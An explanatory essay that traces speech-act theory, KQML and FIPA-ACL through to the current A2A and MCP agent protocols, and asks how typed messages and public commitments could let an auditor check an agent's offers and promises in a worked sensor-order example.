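# Typed messages and explicit commitments in agent-to-agent protocols

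## Speech acts, commitments and earlier agent languages

An agent communication protocol is a set of rules by which software agents from different makers exchange messages. An agent here is a program that acts on someone's behalf, such as by buying goods, booking transport, or handing part of a job to another program. Two open protocols now in use are Agent2Agent (A2A), through which one agent delegates work to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which an AI application reaches outside tools and data. Agents mostly send each other free text through these protocols. The protocols of the 1990s instead used typed messages, whose kind and fields follow a published schema that software can check. Every message carried a performative, a machine-readable label such as "propose" or "refuse" that names the act the sender is performing. Some researchers later also wanted a public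 record of what each agent owed to each of the others.

A buyer's agent orders 200 sensors from a supplier's agent for €4,000. Payment is due by day 2 and delivery by day 7.

Suppose day 8 comes and the sensors haven't arrived. A full copy of the messages would probably help an auditor judge whether either agent had been dishonest, but it isn't obvious what the auditor should look for, since a missed delivery can follow from a lie, a broken truck or a change of mind. Philosophers had worked out much of this problem before anyone wrote agent software, and the designers of the first agent languages borrowed directly from them.

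### Speech acts

A speech act is something a speaker does by saying something, such as asserting, requesting or promising. The idea goes back to J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin noticed that knowing what a sentence means often doesn't tell you how the speaker intends it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Austin called this aspect of an utterance its force, as distinct from its content. John Searle wrote the two together as F(p), a force F applied to a proposition p. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" have the same p but different F.

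Using the right words is not enough to perform a speech act. Someone who mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep has not promised anything. Austin sorted the failures into two kinds. In a misfire, the act never happens, as when a passer-by with no authority "names" a ship, or one person offers a bet and the other doesn't take it. In an abuse, the act happens but falls short of its own standard. The usual example is someone who promises to meet for lunch with no intention of turning up. That person has still promised, which matters for commerce between agents because it means a bad-faith promise binds just as a good-faith one does.

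Searle wrote a classification of speech acts in the summer of 1971 that reached print only in 1975. *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* has five classes, and it became the usual reference for people designing agent languages. (Searle first called the assertives "representatives".)

| Class | An example from an order | Direction of fit | State the speaker expresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertives | "We have 200 in stock." | words to world | belief |
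| Directives | "Send us 200 sensors." | world to words | want |
| Commissives | "We will deliver by day 7." | world to words | intention |
| Expressives | "Sorry about the delay." | none | various, such as regret |
| Declarations | "This order is now closed." | both | none |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates "direction of fit" with an example derived from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever goes into the cart. At the checkout the two lists match word for word. But if the cart had held butter where both lists had margarine, the shopper's mistake would have been in what he bought and the detective's in what he wrote. Assertions are like the detective's list and promises are like the shopper's. A declaration has both directions of fit because saying it makes it so, usually with the backing of an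 institution.

### Four senses of honesty

People complain of dishonesty in at least four different situations, and the vocabulary of speech acts helps to keep them apart.

- Saying what is true. If the supplier's agent reports 200 sensors in stock and the warehouse holds 40, the report fails, whatever the agent believed.
- Saying what one believes. An assertion expresses a belief, and the speaker who lacks that belief is insincere even if the statement happens to be correct.
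- Promising only what one can and intends to do. Searle and Daniel Vanderveken, in their 1985 logic of speech acts, held that a promise must concern something future and within the speaker's control, and that it expresses an intention.
- Keeping promises. Here the test is whether the world came to match the words by the deadline.

Sincerity, in the strict sense, is agreement between what a speaker says and what it believes or intends. It does not guarantee that a statement is true, or that the speaker can or will keep a promise. An agent reading a stale stock file can sincerely say something false, and a flood can prevent a supplier from keeping a sincere promise. A supplier can also keep an insincere promise, for example by taking an order meaning to default and then delivering because a better customer has dropped out.

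The kinds of evidence also differ. An auditor can check the stock report by counting sensors, and needs only a clock and a receipt to check the delivery. Belief and intention are internal to the agent. Ability falls between these cases because a supplier's capacity leaves traces outside the agent, though a buyer may not see them.

### KQML

The first widely known agent language, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a research programme that began around 1990 with modest funding from US government agencies, mainly the defence research agency DARPA. *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, written around 2000 by Labrou and Finin, two of KQML's developers, describes this history. The programme's members wanted expert systems and databases to share knowledge, and they split the job into separate languages: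 one for the facts, one for defining the vocabulary of those facts, and KQML for the sender's attitude toward them. This separation of attitude from content resembles Searle's F(p).

In one KQML example, an agent sends a stock-price server a message with the performative ask-one and the content (PRICE IBM ?price). The server answers with a tell whose content is (PRICE IBM 114). Other fields name the sender, the receiver, the language of the content and the vocabulary it uses, and an identifier links the answer to the question. KQML software reads the content only to find where it ends. Any two systems could therefore use whatever content language they liked, but KQML itself could not detect nonsense in a tell. The set of performatives was open, so a group of developers could add their own if they agreed on the meaning.

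For several years those meanings were described only in loose prose. Labrou and Finin later defined them formally in terms of what each agent believes, knows and wants. Under their definition of tell, the sender must believe the content and know that the receiver wants to know about it. As they point out, this means no agent may volunteer information, so they suggested adding another performative, proactive-tell.

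### FIPA-ACL and the meaning of "inform"

The second language, FIPA-ACL, came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a Swiss non-profit founded in 1996 whose members included telecoms and electronics companies as well as universities. This agent communication language kept KQML's layout but changed the names and the theory. FIPA (2002) defines 22 communicative acts, among them propose, accept-proposal, agree, refuse, request, inform and failure. The only act that every agent must support is not-understood.

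One of FIPA's sample messages answers a call for bids on fifty boxes of plums. Its fields are these:

| Field | Value in the sample | What it tells the receiving software |
|---|---|---|
| performative | propose | the sender is offering to do something on a condition |
| sender, receiver | agents j and i | who is offering, and to whom |
| content | sell 50 boxes of plums, at a price of 5 | the action and its condition |
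| in-reply-to | proposal2 | which earlier message this answers |
| ontology | fruit-market | where the terms "plum" and "price" get their meaning |
| language | fipa-sl | how to parse the content |

The content of this sample, as printed, is missing a closing bracket. A strict parser would catch that error, but no parser can determine whether agent j has any plums.

FIPA wanted more than a parser, though. It gave every act a formal definition in a logic of belief and intention, and most of the others rest on inform. When agent *i* informs agent *j* of a proposition φ, the definition reads:

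```
feasibility precondition:   Bi φ  ∧  ¬Bi (Bifj φ ∨ Uifj φ)
rational effect:            Bj φ
```

*Bi φ* means that *i* believes φ. *Bifj φ* means that *j* has a belief about φ one way or the other, and *Uifj φ* means that *j* at least leans one way. So the sender believes the content, does not think the receiver already has a view on it, and intends the receiver to come to believe it (the second line). To conform, an agent must satisfy the precondition whenever it sends the message. The sender can only hope for the effect, since the receiver remains free to disbelieve the content.

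A strict reading of this definition rules out some ordinary messages. Suppose two agents have settled on a price of €4,000, and one of them repeats the figure to close the conversation. It can't use *inform* to do this, because it knows the other agent already believes the price is €4,000.

FIPA's formal definitions handle promises less well. They define agreeing to do something as informing the other agent that one intends to do it once some condition holds, which makes a commissive into an assertive about the speaker's state of mind. An agent that sincerely sends agree and drops the plan an hour later has broken no rule of the formal model, because its statement was accurate when sent. FIPA's prose description of request-when does mention a "commitment" that persists until the job is done, the requester cancels, or the agent decides that it can no longer honour it and sends a refusal, but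 the formal definition includes none of this. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, noted that neither KQML nor FIPA's language has any commissive performatives, and that some researchers thought them essential for coordination.

The FIPA specification mentions lying in a footnote. It acknowledges that an agent might sometimes not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but places such cases outside its scope.

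### Why an outsider cannot check it

FIPA's definition of inform makes insincerity a breach of the standard. The auditor of the sensor order would want such a rule, but may be unable to tell from a message whether an agent has broken it, because a sincere inform and an insincere one can be identical character for character. FIPA conceded in an annex that how to show that an agent conforms to the formal model was an unsolved problem, and left it to future work.

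Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages*, calls a semantics verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. Checking the syntax is trivial. Checking the meaning involves treating "the sender believes φ" as a specification and determining whether the program meets it, which is in principle ordinary program verification. This fails at the first step because, as Wooldridge put it in the 1999 paper, nobody knows how to attribute beliefs and intentions of FIPA's sort to an arbitrary program. A program that keeps a list named "beliefs" might behave identically to one that keeps nothing of the kind.

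Wooldridge's own remedy was to replace belief with a notion of knowledge that has a definite meaning for any program. An agent knows φ if φ holds in every situation the system could reach in which the agent's local state (its current place in its code plus the contents of its memory) would be the same. He used this notion to define a small language of four performatives, two of which (commit and refrain) are genuine commissives, and gave an example program that provably satisfies the definitions.

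The construction is neat, but it does not help the auditor much, because the proof needs the code of all the agents in the system, and a supplier is unlikely to give that to a customer or a customer's lawyer. Knowledge in this sense also implies truth. An agent working from a stale stock file does not know that the sensors are there, so its report violates the semantics, although nobody would call it a lie. The commissive is even stricter. To commit to delivering before day 7 ends, an agent must already carry the information that it will do so, and few suppliers that deliver by truck can meet that condition. Wooldridge made the language verifiable by removing the distinction between saying what one believes and saying what is true, and he offered it as a proof of concept rather than as a serious proposal for a standard.

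### From mental states to public commitments

Munindar Singh, at North Carolina State University, had argued since 1998 for a different solution, which was to define a message's meaning by what both sides and a bystander can observe rather than by the sender's internal state. Two agents from rival companies can't inspect each other's internal states, so if the meaning of a message depends on them, neither agent can hold the other to it.

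The main tool for this is the social commitment, a publicly recorded obligation of one agent to another to bring something about if a condition holds. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2013) give the standard example of a purchase, where an offer message means that the merchant becomes committed to the customer to deliver the goods in return for payment. The definition doesn't refer to the merchant's beliefs or intentions. Later messages can discharge the commitment or pass it to someone else. They contrast this with how engineers usually specify a protocol between, say, two banks settling a trade. Engineers give the order of the messages but don't state that settling means each bank has met its commitments to the other.

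This helps the auditor with one of the four senses of honesty. If everyone can see that the supplier's agent committed to deliver by day 7, the auditor can check whether it kept its promise by looking at what happened. The auditor still can't tell whether the agent meant to keep the promise when it made it. Singh and others later gave social meanings to reports and other individual messages too, which raises its own difficulties.

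Chopra and colleagues, nine researchers who had argued over these matters for years, agreed that semantics for open systems must rest on social rather than mental concepts, that FIPA's semantics does not suit open settings, and that commitment is an important abstraction. The last point is not surprising, since several of the nine had built their careers on commitments. Their agreement was also limited. Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis thought that commitment alone would not be enough. They stressed that agents communicate to compete and deceive as well as to cooperate, and that an adequate theory must account for this. Frank Dignum warned that the flexibility of meaning-based protocols requires extra computation, which not every application justifies.

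### What happened to FIPA

FIPA had 56 members in June 2002, close to the peak of 60 reported in Greenwood's *FIPA* (2004), and its main specifications became standards that year. On 8 June 2005 it moved into the IEEE Computer Society, explaining on its home page that agent technology needed to work with non-agent technology. *FIPA reborn* (2005), a blog post written that month about the move, described "years of inactivity and decline" and specifications that had failed to win wide support. "Inactivity" may be a little harsh, since Greenwood's 2004 slides list work still under way on modelling and semantics. FIPA's home page, which has a 2022 copyright notice, describes the body as "currently not active".

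People who worked with the standards gave several reasons. One is that the software never implemented the formal semantics. Labrou and Finin wrote that the logics were often uncomputable or had no efficient implementation, and that programmers relied on their own intuitions about what each performative meant. In practice, "using" an agent language meant parsing its messages and queuing them for delivery. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* notes that JADE, a Java platform for building FIPA agents, does not explicitly take the semantic side of FIPA-ACL into account. The add-on supplied, among other things, a check that an inform contains a proposition and not an action.

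Systems that shared a language also often failed to work together. Labrou and Finin blamed small differences in conventions outside the standard, such as how to name an agent, find one and register with a directory. Every project had written its own version of these conventions. In an earlier paper, *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*, Labrou, Finin and Peng complained that the debate over semantics had drawn attention away from such matters. The languages had also developed separately from the web, whose tools most programmers were using by then. Labrou and Finin had an interest in making this point, because they were promoting a web-friendly encoding at the time, but FIPA's own explanation for joining the IEEE also supports it.

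Poslad (2007), in *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction*, also identifies a design flaw. FIPA specified its layers separately, without a common model connecting them, so software could not easily cross-check that a request message contained an action to perform. Poslad nonetheless thought the FIPA model was as relevant as ever, and more promising now that networks had advanced enough to support it. Similarly, *FIPA*, a 1999 paper by the organisation's founder, describes the body as planning for future needs rather than responding to existing problems. One could naturally infer that the standards suffered because they came too early.

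Later explanations of the decline deserve more caution. *Heritage of FIPA-ACL and Speech Acts*, a recent course page, attributes it to the years needed to agree on a shared vocabulary, formal semantics that nobody used, and tools that locked developers into Java. The evidence from the time described above supports the point about semantics. The other two are plausible, but the page gives no evidence for them. Marro (2025), on a web-standards mailing list, argues that languages built on shared vocabularies do not map well to modern agents that work in natural language. This argument concerns whether to revive the approach and can't explain a decline that had set in by 2005.

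The verifiability objection is missing from nearly all of these accounts. Singh and Wooldridge were right that an outsider could not check whether an agent complied with FIPA's definitions, and researchers came to agree with them. But there is little sign that the objection drove users away, since most programmers writing FIPA agents had never implemented the definitions.

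## What current agent protocols already make explicit

Messages in FIPA's language named the act they performed, but messages in A2A, which Google launched in April 2025, have no field for marking their content as an offer, a refusal or a report. They hold text, files or data. A2A instead labels the work, so that a client can tell whether a job it delegated is under way, stuck or finished. Several of FIPA's acts remain in those labels, mostly ones that report how a job is going. The acts that create obligations have largely disappeared.

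### The sensor order in A2A

The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, says in a guide to version 1.0 that the protocol standardises four objects: the Agent Card, the Message, the Task and the Artifact. The sensor order would use all four.

The buyer's agent first fetches the supplier's Agent Card, a file at a standard address that describes the agent. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data types, lists what a card must contain, including a name, a description, a network address and a set of skills. A skill is mostly free text. The reference describes skills as behaviours the agent is "likely to succeed at", which is much weaker than claiming it can do them. The supplier might write "industrial sensors, delivered within a week", but the card has no field for stock, price or delivery time. The supplier can also sign the card, which shows who published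 it and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the agent has the skills it lists.

The buyer's agent then calls an operation named SendMessage. The message could look like this:

```json
{
  "messageId": "m-001",
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "parts": [
    { "text": "Please supply 200 sensors for €4,000. We pay by day 2, you deliver by day 7." },
    { "data": { "item": "sensor", "quantity": 200, "price_eur": 4000,
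                "pay_by_day": 2, "deliver_by_day": 7 } }
  ]
}
```

The role only shows that the message comes from the client, the side that asks for work. Each part holds text, the raw bytes of a file, a URL that points to a file, or structured data. A2A accepts any structured data and doesn't fix the field names, so the second part above only looks like a typed message. If the supplier's software looks for a field called "qty", it may not find the quantity. The data part also leaves out the speech act. The same five values could belong to a firm order, a request for a quote, or the acceptance of a price the supplier had already named. The supplier's agent has to work out which from the text.

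In A2A, an agent that receives a message can reply with a plain message, in which case A2A tracks nothing further, or it can create a Task. A Task has an ID, a current status, a history of messages, any results, and a field for custom metadata. The status consists of a state such as WORKING, a timestamp, and an optional message. A Task has no field for a price, a deadline, or who owes what to whom. By default, SendMessage doesn't return until the Task has ended or paused for input. For a job that takes a week, the sending agent would ask SendMessage to return the Task immediately, then follow it by polling, keeping a stream open, or giving an address for notifications.

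When the work is done, the supplier's agent puts the results in an Artifact, which is made of the same four kinds of parts. The artifact can contain a market report or a piece of code. For an order of two hundred sensors, it would be something like a delivery note, and the buyer would still need someone to count the boxes when they arrive.

On day 8 the auditor would presumably ask for the task's history. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets the agent doing the work decide which messages go into that history. Messages from before the task existed may be missing, and those could easily be the ones in which the two agents settled the terms. The specification states that "Messages MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information." The supplier's agent may also delete a finished task. A buyer that wants evidence therefore has to keep its own copy of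 everything, and the auditor then has to decide whose copy to believe.

### The nine task states

The states are the most tightly defined part of A2A, and each has a short official meaning.

| State | What the agent reports | Can the task continue? |
|---|---|---|
| UNSPECIFIED | the status is unknown | unclear |
| SUBMITTED | it has received and acknowledged the task | yes |
| WORKING | it is processing the task | yes |
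| INPUT_REQUIRED | it needs more input from the user | yes, after the input |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | it needs authentication to proceed | yes, after authentication |
| COMPLETED | the task finished successfully | no |
| FAILED | the task finished with an error | no |
| CANCELED | the task stopped before completion | no |
| REJECTED | it has decided not to perform the task | no |

In Searle's terms, these states are mostly assertives, which the supplier's agent uses to describe its own work. (REJECTED and CANCELED are partly declarations, since setting them also ends the task.) They can therefore help expose false claims about that work. If the supplier's agent sets COMPLETED on day 6 and the buyer saves the update, the buyer has a dated claim in a fixed vocabulary that an auditor can compare with the delivery records.

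The comparison works only if both sides agree on what counts as completing the task. If the supplier's agent understands its job as entering the order in the warehouse system, it can truthfully report COMPLETED on day 1, before any sensors have shipped. A2A defines COMPLETED as a successful finish but doesn't define "successful", so its meaning depends on the free text of the order.

The short list of states also fits some ordinary situations badly. If a supplier ships 120 sensors on day 7 and the other 80 on day 9, there is no state for partial delivery, so its agent would probably leave the task in WORKING and explain the split shipment in a message. A task in one of the four final states accepts no further messages. If ten sensors turn out to be faulty after the agent has reported COMPLETED, the buyer's agent must open a new task for the complaint, though it can cite the old one by its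 ID.

### FIPA's acts in A2A terms

FIPA standardised whole conversations as well as single acts. In its request protocol, one agent asks another to do something, and the other agrees or refuses and, if it agreed, later reports success or failure. Its contract-net protocol is for competitive bidding. A manager sends a call for proposals, bidders answer with a proposal or a refusal, the manager accepts or rejects each proposal, and the winner reports back when the work is over.

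| FIPA act | In the sensor order | Nearest thing in A2A v1.0 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| request | buyer asks for 200 sensors | SendMessage | partial, since the same operation carries questions and corrections |
| call for proposals | buyer invites bids from several suppliers | a separate SendMessage to each | none beyond the text |
| propose | supplier offers a price and a date | a message, perhaps with INPUT_REQUIRED | none beyond the text |
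| accept-proposal, reject-proposal | buyer takes or declines the offer | another SendMessage | none beyond the text |
| agree | supplier undertakes to deliver | SUBMITTED or WORKING | weak |
| refuse | supplier turns the order down | REJECTED | close |
| failure | supplier tried and could not deliver | FAILED | close |
| inform that the action is done | supplier reports delivery | COMPLETED | close |
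| inform of a result | supplier sends the delivery note | Artifact | close |
| cancel | buyer calls the order off | CancelTask, then CANCELED | close, though success isn't guaranteed |
| not-understood | supplier can't interpret the message | an error code | partial, covering format more than meaning |

REJECTED was missing from many descriptions of A2A that circulated in 2025, judging by a list of changes from the Agentic AI Foundation. It is useful because a client no longer has to infer a refusal from the wording of a reply. But an agent may also set REJECTED in the middle of a job, once it "can't or won't proceed". If the supplier's agent starts on the order on day 1, gets a better offer for the same sensors on day 5 and sets REJECTED, the task ends in the same state as if the agent had refused on day 1. The task's history holds messages but not earlier states, so the auditor could tell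 the two cases apart only if someone had saved the earlier updates. FIPA's request-when had the same loophole.

Offers are harder to find. If the supplier's agent wants €4,200, it can put the task into INPUT_REQUIRED and name the new price in the attached message, and the buyer's agent can reply with a message carrying the same task ID. Two agents built on language models would probably have no trouble with this. But software that reads only the typed fields couldn't distinguish this exchange from one in which the supplier asked for a delivery address. It couldn't count an agent's offers or detect that an agent had withdrawn an offer after the other side accepted it.

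The missing acceptance matters more. In FIPA's contract net, a proposal binds the bidder, so accept-proposal turns it into a commitment to do the work. A2A has no equivalent step. Its WORKING state means only that the agent is currently active. It doesn't commit a supplier to finishing an order, let alone by day 7, even though a supplier that has started has presumably taken the order on. An agent can go from WORKING to FAILED or REJECTED, or stay in WORKING for a year, without breaking any rule of the protocol. A court might well treat starting the work as acceptance of the order, as courts sometimes do between human traders, but it would base that on contract law and the text of the messages.

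So if no sensors have been delivered by day 8, the task can still be in the WORKING state, and A2A does not indicate that the delivery is late. The buyer's software could detect the delay if someone had programmed it to compare the date with the deliver_by_day field in its own message.

The buyer also promised to pay by day 2, and A2A provides even less for tracking that promise. Task states describe work that the server does for the client, so to track the payment in the same way, the supplier's agent would have to act as a client and send the buyer's agent a task. Each task could include the other's ID, but no standard field would make delivery conditional on payment.

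A2A partly follows the approach Singh argued for. One of its stated principles is "opaque execution", meaning that agents work together without revealing their plans or internal reasoning, and its states depend on what an agent reports, not on what it believes. A2A therefore avoids the objection to FIPA's formal semantics. Its core has no counterpart to Singh's social commitments, but developers can add them through extensions.

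### Typed elements in MCP

MCP types more than A2A does, but mostly within a single tool call, such as one to a shop's ordering system, and its result. The current version of MCP is dated 28 July 2026.

A server describes each tool with a name, a free-text description and an input schema, which lists the fields that a call should contain. It may also provide an output schema. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server that publishes an output schema must return results that fit it, and clients should check that they do. Suppose the supplier's check_stock tool has an output schema that requires a whole number. The answer "plenty" would fail the check, but 200 would pass even if the warehouse held only 40 sensors. The schema still helps the auditor, because a stock count can show that "200" is false, while "plenty" is much harder to disprove.

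A result can also carry an error flag, which covers service failures, badly formed dates and what MCP's specification calls business logic errors. A supplier that declines to sell to a particular customer could therefore return the same flag as one whose database has crashed, with the difference explained in text. A2A labels the first case REJECTED and the second FAILED.

Tool annotations are closer to promises, because they describe how a tool will behave. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project set out the four behavioural hints in a March blog post.

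| Hint | What "true" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | the tool changes nothing | false |
| destructiveHint | its changes may destroy things as well as add them | true |
| idempotentHint | repeating the same call has no further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | it deals with an open-ended outside world | true |

Under MCP's defaults, a tool with no annotations counts as one that might delete something. If a server labels a tool read-only and the tool then deletes files, the label is false, and anyone with access to the files can detect this. But MCP requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so the label is most useful to a client that already has another reason to believe it.

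The closest thing to a performative in MCP is a user's answer to a server's request for input, a feature called elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three answers. "Accept" means the user explicitly approved, and "decline" means the user explicitly said no. "Cancel" means the user dismissed the request without choosing, for example by closing the window, or that a browser page failed to load. The distinction between declining and cancelling is useful because someone who closed a window has not refused the request, and a server that later reported a refusal would contradict the typed answer.

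What the user accepts depends on how the server asked. If the server presents a form, an accept comes with data that fits a schema. If the form's text reads "Order 200 sensors for €4,000?", an accept is close to FIPA's accept-proposal, although the terms of the deal may exist only in that text. The server can instead send the user to a web page, and must do so for payment credentials. In that case, accept means only that the user agreed to open the page. The client doesn't learn directly whether the user then paid, so the typed answer is weakest for payments, where a buyer and a seller would most want it to be firm.

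MCP also stores little state of its own. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of protocol-level sessions first among the changes from the previous version. A server that needs to keep track of a shopping basket now returns an identifier, which the language model passes back on the next call. The specification recommends that the tool's description state how long the server keeps such data, and gives "baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity" as an example. Such a statement is effectively a commitment by the server, but it is written in free text. MCP has tasks for long-running work, but the July release moved them from the experimental core to an extension.

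### Other protocols

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) has merged with A2A under the Linux Foundation, according to Besen and Gutowska's *What is Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)?* on IBM's site. ACP's maintainers made its code repository read-only on 27 August 2025.

BeeAI's own documents for the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) don't show typed speech acts. The repository's front page, *Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)*, lists six core concepts, none of which is a performative, and the messages in its examples consist of a role and a list of parts. In *Message body structure*, an early draft of the format, a part may be text, an image or an artifact. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026), however, describes ACP as drawing on FIPA and having typed performatives (propose, accept, reject and counter). If that were right, ACP would still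 be important here, because the merger would have discarded a feature that A2A lacks. Kang and Diponegoro cite a different repository, under IBM's name, so they may have had another document in mind. Given how similar "ACP" and "FIPA-ACL" look, a mix-up seems more likely to me than a lost feature.

Kang and Diponegoro describe the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) as a routing protocol that uses decentralised identifiers, which let an agent prove who it is without a central registry. They found no support in it for structured argument between agents. In December 2025, Ecma International, which standardises JavaScript, published the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP). NLIP starts from natural language, the opposite extreme from FIPA's typed messages.

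A wider survey suggests the same. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine actively maintained open-source protocols by counterparty, payload, interaction state, agent discovery and schema flexibility. Every agent-to-agent protocol in the sample has a hybrid payload and tracks interaction state, and two of the nine protocols let agents negotiate message schemas as they go. None of the five dimensions concerns whether a message names its speech act, although the paper's background section discusses KQML's performatives. A dimension is useful in a taxonomy only if it divides the sample, so we would expect this omission if no protocol in the sample had performatives. This is weak evidence, since the researchers may have been interested in other things.

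### A scorecard for governance

Kang and Diponegoro mainly wanted to find out whether these protocols could support groups of agents that make decisions together. Their example is a company that wants five agents to decide whether a proposed system meets its compliance requirements. They listed six things a protocol would need for this: rules of membership, structured deliberation, voting, preservation of dissent, escalation to a human, and an audit trail that nobody can alter unnoticed. A protocol gets 2 points for each one it fully supports, 1 for partial support and 0 for none, for a maximum of 12.

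All five protocols scored very low. MCP and A2A got 1 each, ACP got 2 and ANP got 0. ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard for registries of agents' identities and reputations, got 2. No protocol fully supported anything, and none supported voting, dissent or human escalation at all.

Two of the points look doubtful. ACP got one of its points for partial support of deliberation, based on its supposed propose, accept, reject and counter messages. Without those messages, ACP's score drops to 1 and no protocol scores any points for deliberation. MCP received its single point for audit partly because its sessions kept track of the connection, but the July release removed sessions a month after the June 2026 analysis. Neither correction changes the overall picture much, because the scores were already near the minimum.

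Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that the protocols change quickly, that "partial" is a judgement call, and that the six requirements come from Western organisational theory. They scored only what each specification contains, so people could still build governance on top of a low-scoring protocol. They note that A2A's extensions could in principle carry all six requirements, but that as of June 2026 nobody had proposed an extension that did.

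A low score is little evidence of how well a protocol handles commitments, however. The two parties to the sensor order don't need to vote on anything. The audit requirement is the most relevant to them, because a record of who promised what is more reliable if neither side can quietly edit it, and A2A scored 0 on that requirement. But none of the six requirements covers whether a protocol can state who owes what to whom and by when. Kang and Diponegoro place payment and incentives in a separate layer, and they treat enforcing norms as part of deliberation and voting. A protocol could therefore score 12 with no way to record that the supplier owes 200 sensors, or score close to zero despite having excellent commitment records.

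### Adoption

A2A's developers released version 1.0 in March 2026. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026), the project's own post announcing its move to the Agentic AI Foundation, reports that by late August more than 150 organisations backed the protocol, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft had built support for it into their cloud platforms. An organisation can back a protocol without running it, and FIPA's standards failed despite its long list of members. The cloud support is better evidence of adoption, since it spares developers from building A2A support themselves.

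MCP looks much bigger, although the two projects count different things. In its July release post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main development kits. Downloads overstate use, because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. In the same post, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, an MCP user that makes software for monitoring other software, said agents make nearly 20% of the company's monthly interactive queries. That figure covers only one company, but it measures what agents do. Neither project reports how often agents use its protocol to buy things from each other. The A2A post lists supply chains and financial services among the areas where companies run the protocol in production, but gives no numbers.

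## Labelling each message with its speech act

A2A's messages don't carry performatives, but developers can add them without changing the core protocol by writing an extension, a separately specified addition that an agent can declare and a client can activate. Choosing the labels is harder than adding the field. Researchers have disagreed since the 1990s about which labels to include and whether one list could suit every kind of business.

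### How an A2A extension works

Every extension has a web address, which identifies it and should lead to its specification. A2A Protocol's *Extensions in A2A* describes four kinds.

| Kind | What it adds | Example in the documentation | Possible use for speech acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only | information in the Agent Card | details of an agent's GDPR compliance | a list of the performatives an agent understands |
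| Profile | rules for the content of ordinary messages | every message must contain data that fits a schema | a performative on every message |
| Method | new operations | a search through past tasks | separate operations for making and accepting an offer |
| State-machine | new task states, or new moves between states | none | states such as "offered" and "agreed" |

A performative belongs on ordinary messages, so it fits best in a profile extension. An extension can't add a field to A2A's core data structures or a value to its fixed lists, because other software checks messages against those definitions. The performative therefore has to go into the message's metadata, which accepts any key. The same rule limits state-machine extensions. A new "offered" state would have to be represented by an existing state, probably INPUT_REQUIRED, with a note in the metadata. A client that didn't support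 the extension would see only INPUT_REQUIRED.

The supplier's agent declares the extension in its Agent Card and can mark it as required, but the extension stays off until a client asks for it. The buyer's agent asks by putting the extension's address in the A2A-Extensions header of each request, and the supplier's agent should reply with a list of the extensions it has activated.

This gives suppliers more power than buyers. A supplier can turn away clients that don't label their messages, but a buyer can't use the protocol to require labels, because the supplier's agent may ignore a request for an extension it doesn't support. The buyer can only notice that the extension's address is missing from the reply and choose another supplier. If labels make broken promises easier to prove, unreliable suppliers have the least reason to support labels.

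### The supplier's offer as a typed message

The supplier's offer could look like the following message. It doesn't follow any existing standard, and the extension, its address and its field names are fictional.

```json
{
  "messageId": "s-014",
  "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
  "extensions": ["https://example.com/ext/speech-acts/v1"],
  "parts": [
    { "text": "We can supply 200 sensors for €4,000. You pay by day 2, we deliver by day 7." },
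    { "data": { "item": "sensor", "quantity": 200, "price_eur": 4000,
                "pay_by_day": 2, "deliver_by_day": 7 } }
  ],
  "metadata": {
    "https://example.com/ext/speech-acts/v1/performative": "propose",
    "https://example.com/ext/speech-acts/v1/in_reply_to": "m-001",
    "https://example.com/ext/speech-acts/v1/open_until_day": 1
  }
}
```

The two parts are ordinary A2A content. The metadata keys start with the extension's address so they don't clash with keys from another extension. The label marks the five values in the structured part as an offer, so simple software can count the supplier's offers and check when each one expires.

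When the message arrives, the buyer's agent can run several checks before a language model reads any of the text:

1. The supplier's reply lists the extension as active, with the right version number.
2. "propose" is one of the performatives the extension defines.
3. The structured part has every field a proposal needs, with values of the right type. A price of "negotiable" would fail.
4. Message m-001 exists, and a proposal is a permitted answer to it.
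5. The offer is still open.

These checks cover only the form of the offer. According to A2A's documentation, developers should treat everything in an extension's fields as untrusted input when it comes from an outside party.

One of the agents may not support the extension. If the buyer's agent doesn't support it and the extension is optional, the supplier's agent sends its offer as plain text and data, and the buyer's agent has to infer from the wording that it is an offer. If the extension is required, the supplier's agent should reject the request with an error, so the discussion of sensors never starts. If only the buyer's agent supports the extension, the supplier's agent can ignore the header and reply without labels.

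An agent that supports only version 1 of an extension must not fall back on it when a client asks for version 2, so an upgrade on one side can remove labels from an exchange that previously had them. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a missing label that nobody made an offer. Under A2A Protocol's *Extensions*, an earlier edition of the documentation, however, an agent should return a validation error if a client activates an extension and then breaks its rules, for example by leaving out the performative.

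### Published extensions and proposals

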